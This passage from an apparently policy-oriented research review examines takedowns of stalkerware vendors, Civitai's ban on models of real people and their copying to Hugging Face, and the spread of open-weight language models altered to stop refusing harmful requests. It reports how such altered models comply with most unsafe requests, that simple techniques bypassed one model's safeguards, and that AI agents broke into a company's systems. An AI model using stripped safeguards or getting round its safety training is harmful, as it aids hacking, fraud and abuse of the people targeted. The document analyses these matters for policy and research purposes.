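### Action against vendors

Most stalkerware sends its data to the vendor's server, and the abuser reads it on a website. Shutting down the vendor can therefore disable copies already on victims' phones, which removing the app from a store does not do. However, two of the four families that Vijay and colleagues studied included apps that connected the abuser's phone directly to the victim's.

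In October 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Retina-X, which had sold three monitoring apps, at least some of them marketed to parents and employers. In 2021 it went further and banned the company behind another app, SpyFone, and the company's chief executive from the surveillance business. Such orders can cover apps that were never in Google's store, but they apply only to the people and companies they name, and vendors outside the United States may be beyond the commission's reach.

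Vendors have also closed because they failed to protect the data they collected. Gibson and colleagues tested a store app from one of them, pcTattletale, which sent people to software on the company's own website. The company survived Google's later removal of a listing, but its founder shut it down after a hacker broke into its systems in May 2024. In January 2026 the founder pleaded guilty in US federal court, in the first successful federal prosecution of a stalkerware maker in more than a decade. A Polish vendor also closed after a breach in 2023.

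Breaches are a terrible way to enforce a ban because they expose victims' messages and locations as well as abusers' identities. They also don't always shut a vendor down. The app openly sold for spying on partners had several security failures before it returned under a new name as a product for parents.

Nobody seems to have measured whether customers give up or buy a competing product after a vendor closes. Vijay and colleagues found no shared servers or unusual shared code among the four families, which appeared to be genuine competitors. Authorities would therefore have to pursue them one at a time, whereas shared web addresses exposed hundreds of the disguised nudify apps at once.

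In August 2025, Google also announced a plan for a rule that would cover apps from outside its store. Most Android phones would install apps only from developers who had verified their identity with Google. The requirement was due to begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend to other countries from 2027. After developers objected, Google said it would still let experienced users install unverified apps if they accepted the risk.

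Identity checks should make it harder for a vendor Google has blocked to return under a new name, and could give prosecutors someone to pursue. But a commercial stalkerware company may be willing to register, since it already has a website, a brand and paying customers. The checks would achieve little against such a company unless Google also refused or revoked registration for apps that covertly spy on people. The option for experienced users has the same weakness as Android's other warnings, because the person accepting the risk may be the abuser.

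## Image models after Civitai banned real people's likenesses

Researchers can follow a banned image model more closely than a banned phone app, because every model file has a digital fingerprint that copying doesn't change. In the best-documented case, Civitai, a popular hub for image models, banned all models of real people in May 2025. By July, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face. These were a small part of what Civitai deleted, but nobody knows how many survived elsewhere.

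### Models of real people before the ban

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which had been downloaded a total of 14.9 million times since November 2022. Users added almost 2,400 of them in December 2024. Many of the people depicted were not really celebrities. More than 1,000 models had tags related to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

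The often-repeated figure that 96 per cent of these models depict women comes from a smaller group. Hawkins and colleagues checked models from two popular families on Civitai and Hugging Face and found 2,083 meant to depict an identifiable person, of which 2,008 depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded on Civitai, 97 depicted women.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used a different label, "person of interest". In January 2025, 33,804 of 221,304 adapters on Civitai (15 per cent) were flagged as depicting such a person. This count must overlap heavily with the 34,439, so we can't add the two. Wagner and Cetinic matched the adapters to 8,243 different people.

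Neither count measures how many people made sexual images. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its own pages, and only 77 of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude". But the rule did not cover what users did with models after downloading them. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes online groups whose members combined a model of a real person with a pornographic one on their own machines. Civitai allowed both kinds of model, so each upload could comply with the rules even if many users wanted to combine them.

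### Why adapters are easy to make and copy

An image model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. Training an adapter leaves those tables unchanged and produces a small correction for some of them. If W is a table with d rows and d columns, the corrected table is:

W′ = W + B × A

Here B has d rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, so the correction needs 2 × d × r numbers instead of d × d. With d = 1,000 and r = 8, that is 16,000 numbers instead of a million, or 1.6 per cent.

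Adapters store so little that their files can be tiny. One of the 30 most downloaded on Civitai was listed at one megabyte, smaller than many phone photos. Training an adapter can also be quick and require few images. Hawkins and colleagues found creators who had used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and a video tutorial whose maker promised results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

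Someone with a suitable graphics card and some patience can train a replacement for a deleted adapter using photos from social media, but a beginner has to find a finished one or pay someone to make it. A ban could reduce the supply of finished adapters if it discourages the most productive creators. Only 2,804 users had uploaded a "Celebrity" model to Civitai. One of them had uploaded 975, and about half had uploaded just one.

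### How well Civitai enforced its earlier rules

Civitai also let users offer payment for a model or image they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62 per cent were for an adapter. In 323 requests the user wanted a real person depicted, and 289 of those targeted women. Only 24 of the 323 were classed as adult content, but an adapter requested for non-sexual images can also help make sexual ones.

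Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for real people, saying that only non-sexual images for non-commercial use were allowed and explaining how the person could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6 per cent of the non-adult requests but only 58.3 per cent (14 of 24) of the adult ones, where it mattered most. With so few adult requests, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Requests that carried the notice still stayed online.

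In August 2024, Civitai banned all paid requests for real people's likenesses. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests persisted and were still on the site when they wrote their paper. They don't compare the number of new requests before and after the ban, so the ban may have reduced them without ending them.

Civitai seems to have been stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either hub designed for photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. The company could evidently enforce a rule at upload when it prioritised the rule.

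### From stricter rules to a ban

Civitai announced new restrictions on 23 April 2025 after pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the company banned several kinds of extreme content. It still allowed models of real people but made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from them.

This didn't satisfy the company that handled Civitai's card payments. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai had to stop taking cards on 23 May. The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, including innocent ones and film characters with a recognizable actor's face. Civitai called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited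 the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act.

Payment companies had more influence over model hubs than they seem to have had over nudify websites, which could switch to cryptocurrency. Civitai wanted to remain a mainstream business, so losing card payments led it to delete even free files. In July, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that another hub had "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason. That left fewer convenient places to host the models Civitai had deleted.

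The May announcement gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their own files. Some other users had started saving models weeks earlier, when Civitai first disclosed the pressure from its payment processor. But within days of the ban, complaints on Telegram and Maiberg's searches indicated that models had gone, and one archiver said that "many thousands" could no longer be backed up. A prolific maker of fake pornography complained of being badly affected.

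The warning in April therefore probably helped archivers more than the grace period in May did. A hub that wants to limit copying could remove the files first and explain afterwards. This would hurt creators of legitimate models, such as someone who had trained an adapter on their own face and kept no other copy.

### What reappeared on Hugging Face

By July 2025 the archivers' chat group had hundreds of members. The members had software for uploading models to Hugging Face in batches, and they gave the copies generic names so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not find them. Users could look up a deleted model on a separate website, which linked to the copies.

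Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with their fingerprints. A reporter checked the list against that website and found over 5,000 of the models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Compared with the 33,804 adapters flagged in January, this is:

5,000 ÷ 33,804 ≈ 15 per cent

However, 404 Media also reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, which would make the share 10 per cent. Both totals could be right. If users kept adding about 2,400 models a month, they would have added nearly 10,000 more by late May. The ban also covered film characters whom uploaders may not have flagged as real people.

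The share of models that survived could be higher than either figure, because the reporter looked for copies on one hub, through one website, while the archivers were still uploading. Creators could have posted their models elsewhere, and anyone who had downloaded a model still had it. But the share of distinct models that survived could also be lower if the 5,000 included several versions of the same model.

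The share of files may also understate how much useful material remained. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models made up 0.3 per cent of the total but almost 10 per cent of downloads. If archivers saved popular models first, the 5,000 could represent far more than 15 per cent of past downloads.

Duplication has a similar effect. If four adapters of the same actress each had an independent 15 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 per cent. The most famous people, with dozens of adapters each, would almost certainly still have one. The ban probably did more to protect people with only one or two, such as minor internet personalities, provided nobody made a new adapter of them.

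None of this shows how many people used the copies. People who had relied on Civitai's search page now needed to know about the lookup website to find the copies, and many casual users may not have. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that deepfake posting on other sites was higher than forecast over the same months, so the loss of Civitai's models did not cause an obvious fall in the number of fakes.

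### What Hugging Face removed

More than a week after 404 Media's report, Transformer found that the models were still online and sent Hugging Face a list of their addresses. By 24 July 2025, Hugging Face had removed some of them. Those that remained included a video model whose description referred to a film an actress had made at 15. Hugging Face hadn't banned the most prolific uploaders, and their accounts still offered many other models for making fake pornography.

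One of the models that Transformer found, of a teenage-looking actress, had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. Someone had uploaded it well before Civitai's ban, so Civitai's deletions weren't the source of all this material.

The two hubs also had different rules. Civitai now prohibited any likeness of a real person, while 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly forbade such models unless they were for sexual or deceptive use. Hawkins and colleagues, who read the policy earlier, quoted a broader rule against content published without the consent of the people represented. Nearly all of the 5,000 models would probably have violated that rule. On 404 Media's reading, a moderator would need evidence of sexual or deceptive use, which a file name like "Test model" doesn't provide.

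Nobody appears to have rechecked the 5,000 files, so the number that Hugging Face eventually removed is unknown. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Maggie Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee asked the company how many tools it had identified that could make such images and how many it had removed. She noted that Hugging Face had reportedly admitted to a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools, and had said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site.

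That objection doesn't apply to copies of known files. Hugging Face could compare the fingerprint of each upload with a list of models Civitai had deleted, without examining anyone's prompts or pictures. The reporter used the same kind of list to find the 5,000. Altering a file could evade this check, but archivers who want to preserve the originals have a reason not to do that.

### A wider census in 2026

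The largest survey of harmful image models, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), covers much more than real people's likenesses. It examines eight hubs, with data up to 31 May 2026. The researchers grouped everything that seven of the hubs' policies prohibited or restricted into ten categories; the eighth hub, an archive, had no published policy. They then searched the hubs for 99 related keywords, such as "nudify" and "weapon", and collected 42,906 candidates. They used an AI model to read the descriptions and discard anything that did not generate images from text, which left 28,948. The AI model classed 23,947 of these as advertised for a harmful purpose.

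Two experts checked a sample of 500 and found that about 88 per cent of the harmful labels were correct, and that the classifier had applied about 94 per cent of the labels it should have. The definition of harm is broad, however, and a model can belong to several categories. Sexual content accounted for 76 per cent of the models, much of it apparently cartoons or invented people, and intellectual property infringement for 38 per cent. Only 935 models, or about 4 per cent, were for depicting real people.

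Wang and colleagues report that 40.76 per cent of the models were "mirrored across hubs", meaning that 9,760 of the 23,947 entries were copies from another hub. This is not the share of original models that had been copied, because the study counts an original and each of its copies as separate models. Of the copies, 8,318 were in the archive, where every entry is a copy by design. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 entries, or 9 per cent, were labelled as copies.

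The study also highlights that 11.99 per cent of the models stayed accessible after a ban. That is 997 of the archive's 8,318 entries, all of which had come from Civitai and were no longer there. The 997 make up 4 per cent of all 23,947 entries. Creators may have deleted some of the 997 from Civitai themselves.

We can't calculate a survival rate from these percentages without knowing how many models Civitai removed in total. If it removed 2,000 of this kind, the archive lists half of them, but if it removed 20,000, the archive lists 5 per cent. An entry in the archive also doesn't guarantee that the file still exists. About 69 per cent of entries had a direct link to a stored file, while the rest only pointed to pages on other hubs.

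Many of the archive's links led to Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues found 3,820 files in 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. About a third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each. Four-fifths had no description or an empty one, and only 12 per cent had Hugging Face's label for adult material. A company that waits for reports will miss most files like these, because visitors can't tell what they are. But reviewing 424 accounts is manageable, and closing the worst of them would remove many files at once.

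### The supposed migration of April 2025

Wang and colleagues also describe a "sudden mass migration" from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. April 2025 accounts for more of the models in their data than any other month. The archive held 62 per cent of that month's models, and 79 per cent of those had arrived on 24 April. They suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of platform.

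Bulk copying by people other than the developers would leave the same dates, because a program that imported Civitai's catalogue in one run could give thousands of entries a single upload date. Bulk copying seems more likely, since the archive exists to collect models from other hubs and a small number of accounts stored most of its files. Four developers had even filled the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, partly so that automated moderation might remove unauthorised copies.

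The figures for Civitai don't suggest an exodus either. Wang and colleagues found 451 harmful models that developers had added to the site in April 2025 and 446 from May. These counts include only models that were still online when the researchers collected their data, so they leave out any that Civitai had already deleted. Still, only 17 per cent of the 5,728 archive entries from Civitai had disappeared from the original site, so most of the models were available in both places.

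The timing suggests that the new rules prompted someone to make copies. To find out whether developers moved, researchers could check whether the original creators owned the accounts that uploaded the copies. They could also check whether models that broke the new rules were more likely to be copied that day than models that complied.

### Why the counts before and after the ban don't match

These studies' counts of real-person models, 34,439 and later 935, cover different things, so they do not show that the number fell by 97 per cent.

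| Source | Date of data | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Civitai adapters flagged as real people | 33,804 |
| 404 Media | July 2025 | Deleted Civitai models found on Hugging Face | Over 5,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | Models on eight hubs advertised for depicting real people | 935 |

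Hawkins and colleagues could list every model with a particular tag, but Wang and colleagues relied on keyword searches and on what uploaders wrote, so they could easily miss a model with a woman's name and no other description. They found 621 harmful models of all kinds through Hugging Face's search engine, although 404 Media had found over 5,000 models of real people there the previous year. Hugging Face may have deleted some in between, but generic file names could also explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound.

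Counting copies separately has the opposite effect, since the 935 may represent fewer than 935 different models. According to their descriptions, at least 16 of them targeted particular social media creators and were trained on those creators' posts. Uploaders were therefore still advertising models of identifiable people on some hubs a year after Civitai's ban.

Civitai deleted tens of thousands of models of real people, so the number on its own site fell. To measure what happened elsewhere, researchers could search every hub for the fingerprints on Wagner and Cetinic's list and repeat the search every few months. They would have to count newly made adapters separately, because those would not be on the list.

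Download counts can't yet show whether the ban slowed the spread of these models. Entries in the archive show an average of 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai. But the archive copies descriptions from other hubs and may copy their download counts too, so these figures could include downloads from long before the ban. Researchers would need to record the counts for the same files on several dates.

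### Tools that don't need an adapter

Newer image editors can undress someone using a single photo, so the user doesn't need an adapter trained on that person. In June 2026 AI Forensics tested the models behind Hugging Face's leading image-editing Spaces with one short, plain request and an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven of the nine models complied. It also examined the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces and found that only 3 per cent checked the resulting images for explicit content and none checked the user's request.

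Recognizable people appeared in only 3.6 per cent of the 1,081 requests that AI Forensics logged on its own Spaces. Most of the others involved ordinary people, although the researchers couldn't always tell whether a photo showed a real person. Nearly 7 per cent of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Civitai's ban mainly removed models of people with some public profile, so it would have done little to stop these users even if every copy had been deleted.

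Other companies run image models on their own servers for paying customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the harmful models available through two such companies, and 59 per cent of these had come from Civitai. Customers don't need a powerful computer, but the companies can withdraw a model from all of them at once.

Hugging Face has the same power over its Spaces. In August 2026 AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make nonconsensual sexual images, and used it to find several that could. This kind of test doesn't rely on a Space's name or description, which may be vague or missing. If Hugging Face removed a Space, people could still download the underlying model unless the company removed that too.

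## Open-weight language models with their safety training removed

People alter open-weight language models to stop them refusing harmful requests, and many then share the results on model hubs. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these models. Civitai banned models of real people, but Hugging Face hasn't banned altered language models as a category, so researchers have no ban to evaluate. They have counted the models, their copies and the programs that use them, which gives some idea of how much a ban would have to cover.

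### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan. BitTorrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so no company hosts it. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and Meta filed takedown requests.

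In a notice that GitHub published, Meta (2023) complained of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its material. GitHub applied the complaint to a network of 403 repositories under its policy for large groups of forks. Some of these repositories may have held only links or download scripts. The notice couldn't affect copies shared over BitTorrent.

That June, two US senators wrote to Meta that the full model had appeared online within days, making it "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The notices clearly didn't undo the leak. They may have slowed the model's spread, but nobody seems to have published download figures from before and after them. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so most people no longer had a reason to look for the leaked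 one.

### Originals and compressed copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers altered models that appeared on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 such models and 8,164 copies of them compressed to run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 copies per model.

The people who alter models are mostly different from those who publish compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts published altered originals and at least 1,011 published compressed copies, but only 24 per cent of the first group did both. Most of the accounts that altered models had published just one. Copying was far more concentrated, and three accounts published 52 per cent of the copies.

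In late 2025, a new program automated the work, and the average number of original models altered each month rose from about 89 to about 338. In the earlier model of uploads and removals, a hub would have to remove altered models 3.8 times as fast to keep the number online from growing.

These counts are uncertain. An AI model sorted 17,727 search results in a single pass and discarded 30 per cent of them, but nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. 10a Labs also looked for models only on Hugging Face and for applications only on public GitHub pages. Its data leave out anything that Hugging Face had deleted before the search.

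### What removals would achieve

10a Labs argues that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability" because the copies stay up in other people's accounts. This is true of the most copied models. One account's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. The other 3,279 originals averaged fewer than two, and some may have had none. Deleting an original with no copies would take the model off the hub.

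Hugging Face could also remove the copies, since all 8,164 were on its site. The argument assumes it would delete only the originals. Matching digital fingerprints wouldn't find the copies, because compression changes the file, but uploaders often name the model they started from. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used these links to identify 11,598 models without effective safeguards. They tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all of them lacked effective safeguards. A hub could use the same method to find copies of any model it removes.

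Copies on other hubs would survive a ban. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33 per cent, on at least one of five other hubs. They searched by author and model name, so they would have missed renamed copies. The 33 per cent share is larger than the 9 per cent of entries labelled as copies on ordinary image-model hubs, but the two studies counted differently.

Closing the largest copying accounts would remove more files than closing the same number of accounts that alter models. The three largest had 2,905, 936 and 364 copies. Without them:

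8,164 − (2,905 + 936 + 364) = 3,959 copies

3,959 ÷ 3,471 ≈ 1.1 copies per original

The average doesn't show how many originals would lose every copy, and 10a Labs doesn't report that number. If the remaining copies were spread evenly, every original would still have at least one. If they were concentrated on popular models, with ten copies each, only about 396 originals would have any. Other accounts could also replace the lost copies, and if they remade half of them, the average would return to about 1.7.

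One of these three accounts, the one with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. The paper says these copies "continue to persist" elsewhere, but it reports no search for them. It also doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner closed the account. Researchers could still use the list of 936 to check how many of the originals have another compressed copy, and whether downloads of those copies rose after the account disappeared.

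The largest accounts look even more important when measured by downloads. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 repositories from 1,303 Hugging Face accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. Five accounts supplied 60.6 per cent of the downloads, and 20 supplied 85.8 per cent. The abstract attributes the first figure to the top 5 per cent of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but the detailed results show that it was five accounts.

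Closing those five accounts would therefore interrupt the usual source of most downloads, though many users could probably find another copy. It could also remove a lot of harmless material. The third-largest copying account in the 10a Labs data has published more than 26,000 models, and only a small share of them are altered. A hub could delete only the altered models, but it would have to keep checking what the account uploads.

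### Why applications multiplied

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models. Chatbots made up 37 per cent, cybersecurity tools 16 per cent and document-processing programs another 16 per cent. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous.

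Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before the jump in altered originals. 10a Labs concludes that growth depended more on how easily developers could install a model than on how many models existed. It reports that 43 per cent of the applications' instructions mentioned one registry, from which a user can install a model with a single command, while 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. About 30 per cent of the applications used one family of altered models, which the registry offered by default.

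If this is right, removing a model from the registry could slow its spread more than removing it from a hub, even though the file would still exist. That fits the evidence from Tornado Cash, where convenient access seemed to matter more than access to the code. But the timing is weak evidence, because AI software in general also grew rapidly in 2025. A better test would compare these applications with ones that use unaltered models from the same registry. If both groups grew at the same rate, general growth would be enough to explain the popularity of altered models.

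The number of applications is also a poor measure of the number of users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. Many were probably personal projects that hardly anyone else ran.

### Comparing the counts

Journalists have also published totals. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported a tenfold rise since 2024 in the number of models altered by one common method. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted models by their tags.

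| Source | Data up to | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with terms that suggest altered safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merged models and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models altered by one common method | Over 6,000 |
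| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as altered | Over 6,500 |

The numbers don't form a trend because each source used its own definition, but they consistently show that most of the supply consists of copies. Compressed versions made up 74.5 per cent of the models that Lin and colleagues found and about 70 per cent of the originals and copies in the 10a Labs data.

Total downloads differ much more. Lin and colleagues' average implies about 179 million, four times Sokhansanj's total. Ten models account for nearly half of those downloads, and at least seven of the ten are ordinary releases that nobody had altered, so a ban on altered models wouldn't cover them. The study includes them because their developers never gave them effective safeguards.

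Sokhansanj reports that one popular unaltered model had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all 8,608 repositories combined. Some of those repositories may not be altered models, since the search terms used to find them included "roleplay".

In tests, altered models usually comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0 per cent on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unaltered models. Lin and colleagues used different requests and found 69 per cent compliance, compared with 23 per cent for models with safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that two altered models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of harmful requests in a test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism.

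### Evidence of criminal use

The studies differ on what share of applications are malicious. Two security professionals reviewed the 229 applications that Lin and colleagues found on GitHub and judged only 14, or 6 per cent, to be malicious. They thought most of the others had benign purposes. Eleven of the 14 were for role-play, including one that imitated Hitler, and the other three were for adult storytelling. 10a Labs reported a much higher share, 25 per cent. Its data are newer, so the share may have risen, but its broader search and unchecked AI classifier could also explain the difference.

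Both studies classify software by its purpose, so neither counts crimes. Erotic role-play between fictional adults is legal in many places, and someone may use a cybersecurity tool to test their own network.

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings involving these models. Twenty advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to commercial criminal chatbots. The number of listings is small, but many people can use the same instructions.

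The same study identified 52 websites that ran such models for customers. Role-play, often erotic, was again the most common service, offered by 37 of the sites. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users. Nearly half of the sites were breaking the licence of a model they used, so the models' developers may be able to act against these hosted services.

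Evidence about individual offenders is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI. *Guardrails Under Test* cites more than 30 real AI-assisted plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, but it doesn't say how many involved an altered model. Running a model at home leaves no record with its developer, so the true number may be higher than investigators know.

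### What the hubs prohibit and remove

Hugging Face's rules prohibit content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code" and models designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026). A model that answers every question can do these things without having been designed for them, and it is unclear whether the rules allow such a model.

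Hugging Face says it decides what to moderate by looking at where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. The company usually can't observe how people use a downloadable model, and it depends on users to report problems. Its automatic scans check whether a file contains malware, not whether a model will write it. Only 16.5 per cent of the models that Lin and colleagues found carried a warning that they were not for all audiences, and models with that warning remain available.

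In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The uploader had openly marketed it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered version whose name didn't mention offensive hacking, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one and kept others. Uploaders could reasonably conclude that changing a model's description is enough to keep it on the site.

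Removing altered versions of GLM-5.3 may matter less than it seems, because the official release has weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past these safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI. If they are right, a hacker who can't find an altered copy could often use the original instead.

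No hub appears to have carried out a mass removal of altered language models in 2026, and nobody has published a measured effect of the smaller removals. After Lin and colleagues reported their findings to the hubs, two of the smaller hubs promised to improve their services. One of these hosted 2,473 of the models. Repeating the search on that hub would show how many it removed, and searching the other hubs could show whether those models reappeared there.

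The developer of a popular program for altering models told Michigan Public that he was working to keep the program available if hubs removed the models made with it. Even a complete removal might not last long, because people could make new altered models. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that all could be modified to bypass their protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

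### Legitimate uses

Security researchers want models that will discuss attacks, because ordinary ones sometimes refuse to help defenders. The head of an AI security company told Michigan Public that altered models can help with such research and with catching criminals. A terrorism researcher said police could use the models to simulate possible attacks.

Hugging Face ran into a related problem after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this didn't work (Boudier, 2026, *Be Ready Before the Attack*). Boudier advises other companies to have an open model ready on their own machines. This is a good argument for open-weight models, but it doesn't show that defenders need models without any safety training.

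People also alter models to remove political restrictions. Chinese developers train their models to comply with state information controls, and users outside China can often undo much of this, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. A rule against all models altered to refuse less would cover these versions. The developer who is preparing for removals objects more broadly to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask. Removing altered models from hubs would also affect people unequally, because organisations with skilled staff could make their own.

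A hub could restrict altered models without deleting them, for example by requiring users to log in and accept conditions. Researchers would keep their access, while some casual users would probably give up. But Sokhansanj notes that people who repost a model often drop the login requirement its original developer imposed. Hugging Face would have to apply the restriction to the compressed copies as well for it to have much effect.

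## Which findings carry over to open-weight models

Any forecast of what a ban on altered language models would achieve must rely on experience with other tools, which differ from open-weight models in five important ways.

### Five features that change a ban's effect

| Feature | Earlier tools | Open-weight models | Expected effect of a ban | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a server | Booters, nudify websites and most stalkerware need one | None, unless the user chooses a hosted service | Weaker | People who had downloaded DeepNude reposted it after its maker withdrew it |
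| Size and cost of copying | Small for code, large for a film collection | Tiny for an adapter, large for the biggest language models | Weaker for small files | Adapters that Civitai deleted reappeared on Hugging Face |
| Skill and hardware | Little for websites and phone apps | More, especially for large models | Stronger against casual users | Tornado Cash lost most of its use after its main websites closed |
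| Updates or payment | Booters and many stalkerware vendors need paying customers | None after the download, but hubs need income | Weaker for files, stronger for hubs | Civitai deleted models to satisfy payment companies |
| Arrival of a better substitute | Slow for piracy sites, fast for booters | Often within months | Weaker if the ban covers only one model | Llama 2 replaced the leaked LLaMA within five months |

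Whether a tool needs a server probably makes the biggest difference. Booter customers relied on the operators' equipment, and even intruders with pirated copies of Cobalt Strike needed a control server. Someone who makes fake nudes on a home computer needs neither. An AI agent that breaks into companies has to contact its targets, so internet companies can still disconnect the machines it attacks from, even if they never learn which model it uses.

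Copying costs vary more than people tend to assume. A language model's size is roughly:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Takedowns may slow the spread of the largest models more than that of small ones, because large files are harder for volunteers to host. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 4 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can download the compressed version in about five minutes. A model with 700 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes even at 4 bits, which would take almost eight hours to download on the same connection. A determined person will wait that long, but few volunteers can afford to serve a file that size to thousands of strangers. BitTorrent, which spread the leaked LLaMA, may reduce this difference because it divides the uploading among the people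 downloading.

Size also affects who can run a model. The 4-gigabyte version fits easily on a gaming computer's graphics card, while the 350-gigabyte version needs several specialized processors. Most people would have to rent these, so a company could again refuse them service, though it would first have to find out what they were running. For small models, the main obstacle is skill, and people need less of it whenever someone publishes an easier installer.

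A model file also needs no maintenance. Stalkerware vendors have to keep up with new versions of Android, and their customers often pay by subscription, but a language model downloaded today will work the same way in five years. Payment companies can only pressure whoever distributes the file. That worked against Civitai because the company wanted to keep accepting card payments, but it would not stop people from sharing the file over BitTorrent.

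Frequent new releases can weaken a ban, because a better model may soon replace the one removed, but they also make surviving copies of the old model less appealing. A hub that kept removing altered versions of each new release might leave casual users with last year's models. That delay would matter more for hacking, where defences improve, than for fake nudes, where last year's models are already good enough to hurt someone. Removals would also have to be constant, since people alter hundreds of models a month.

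### Is removal futile, useful or mostly a burden?

10a Labs, the security company that counted altered models, says that removing the originals does little to reduce availability. Most of the deepfake developers who discussed removal with Widder and colleagues also expected it to fail. They are right that files survive removal, as the leaked LLaMA and many of the adapters Civitai deleted did. But a file can survive without many people using it, as when Tornado Cash's code soon returned to GitHub but use of the service stayed low.

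Ding and colleagues take a milder view. They call the present approach "a reactive game of whack-a-mole" and say that taking down individual images, apps or models is not enough. They recommend studying how the technologies depend on one another and acting on several at once, rather than ending takedowns.

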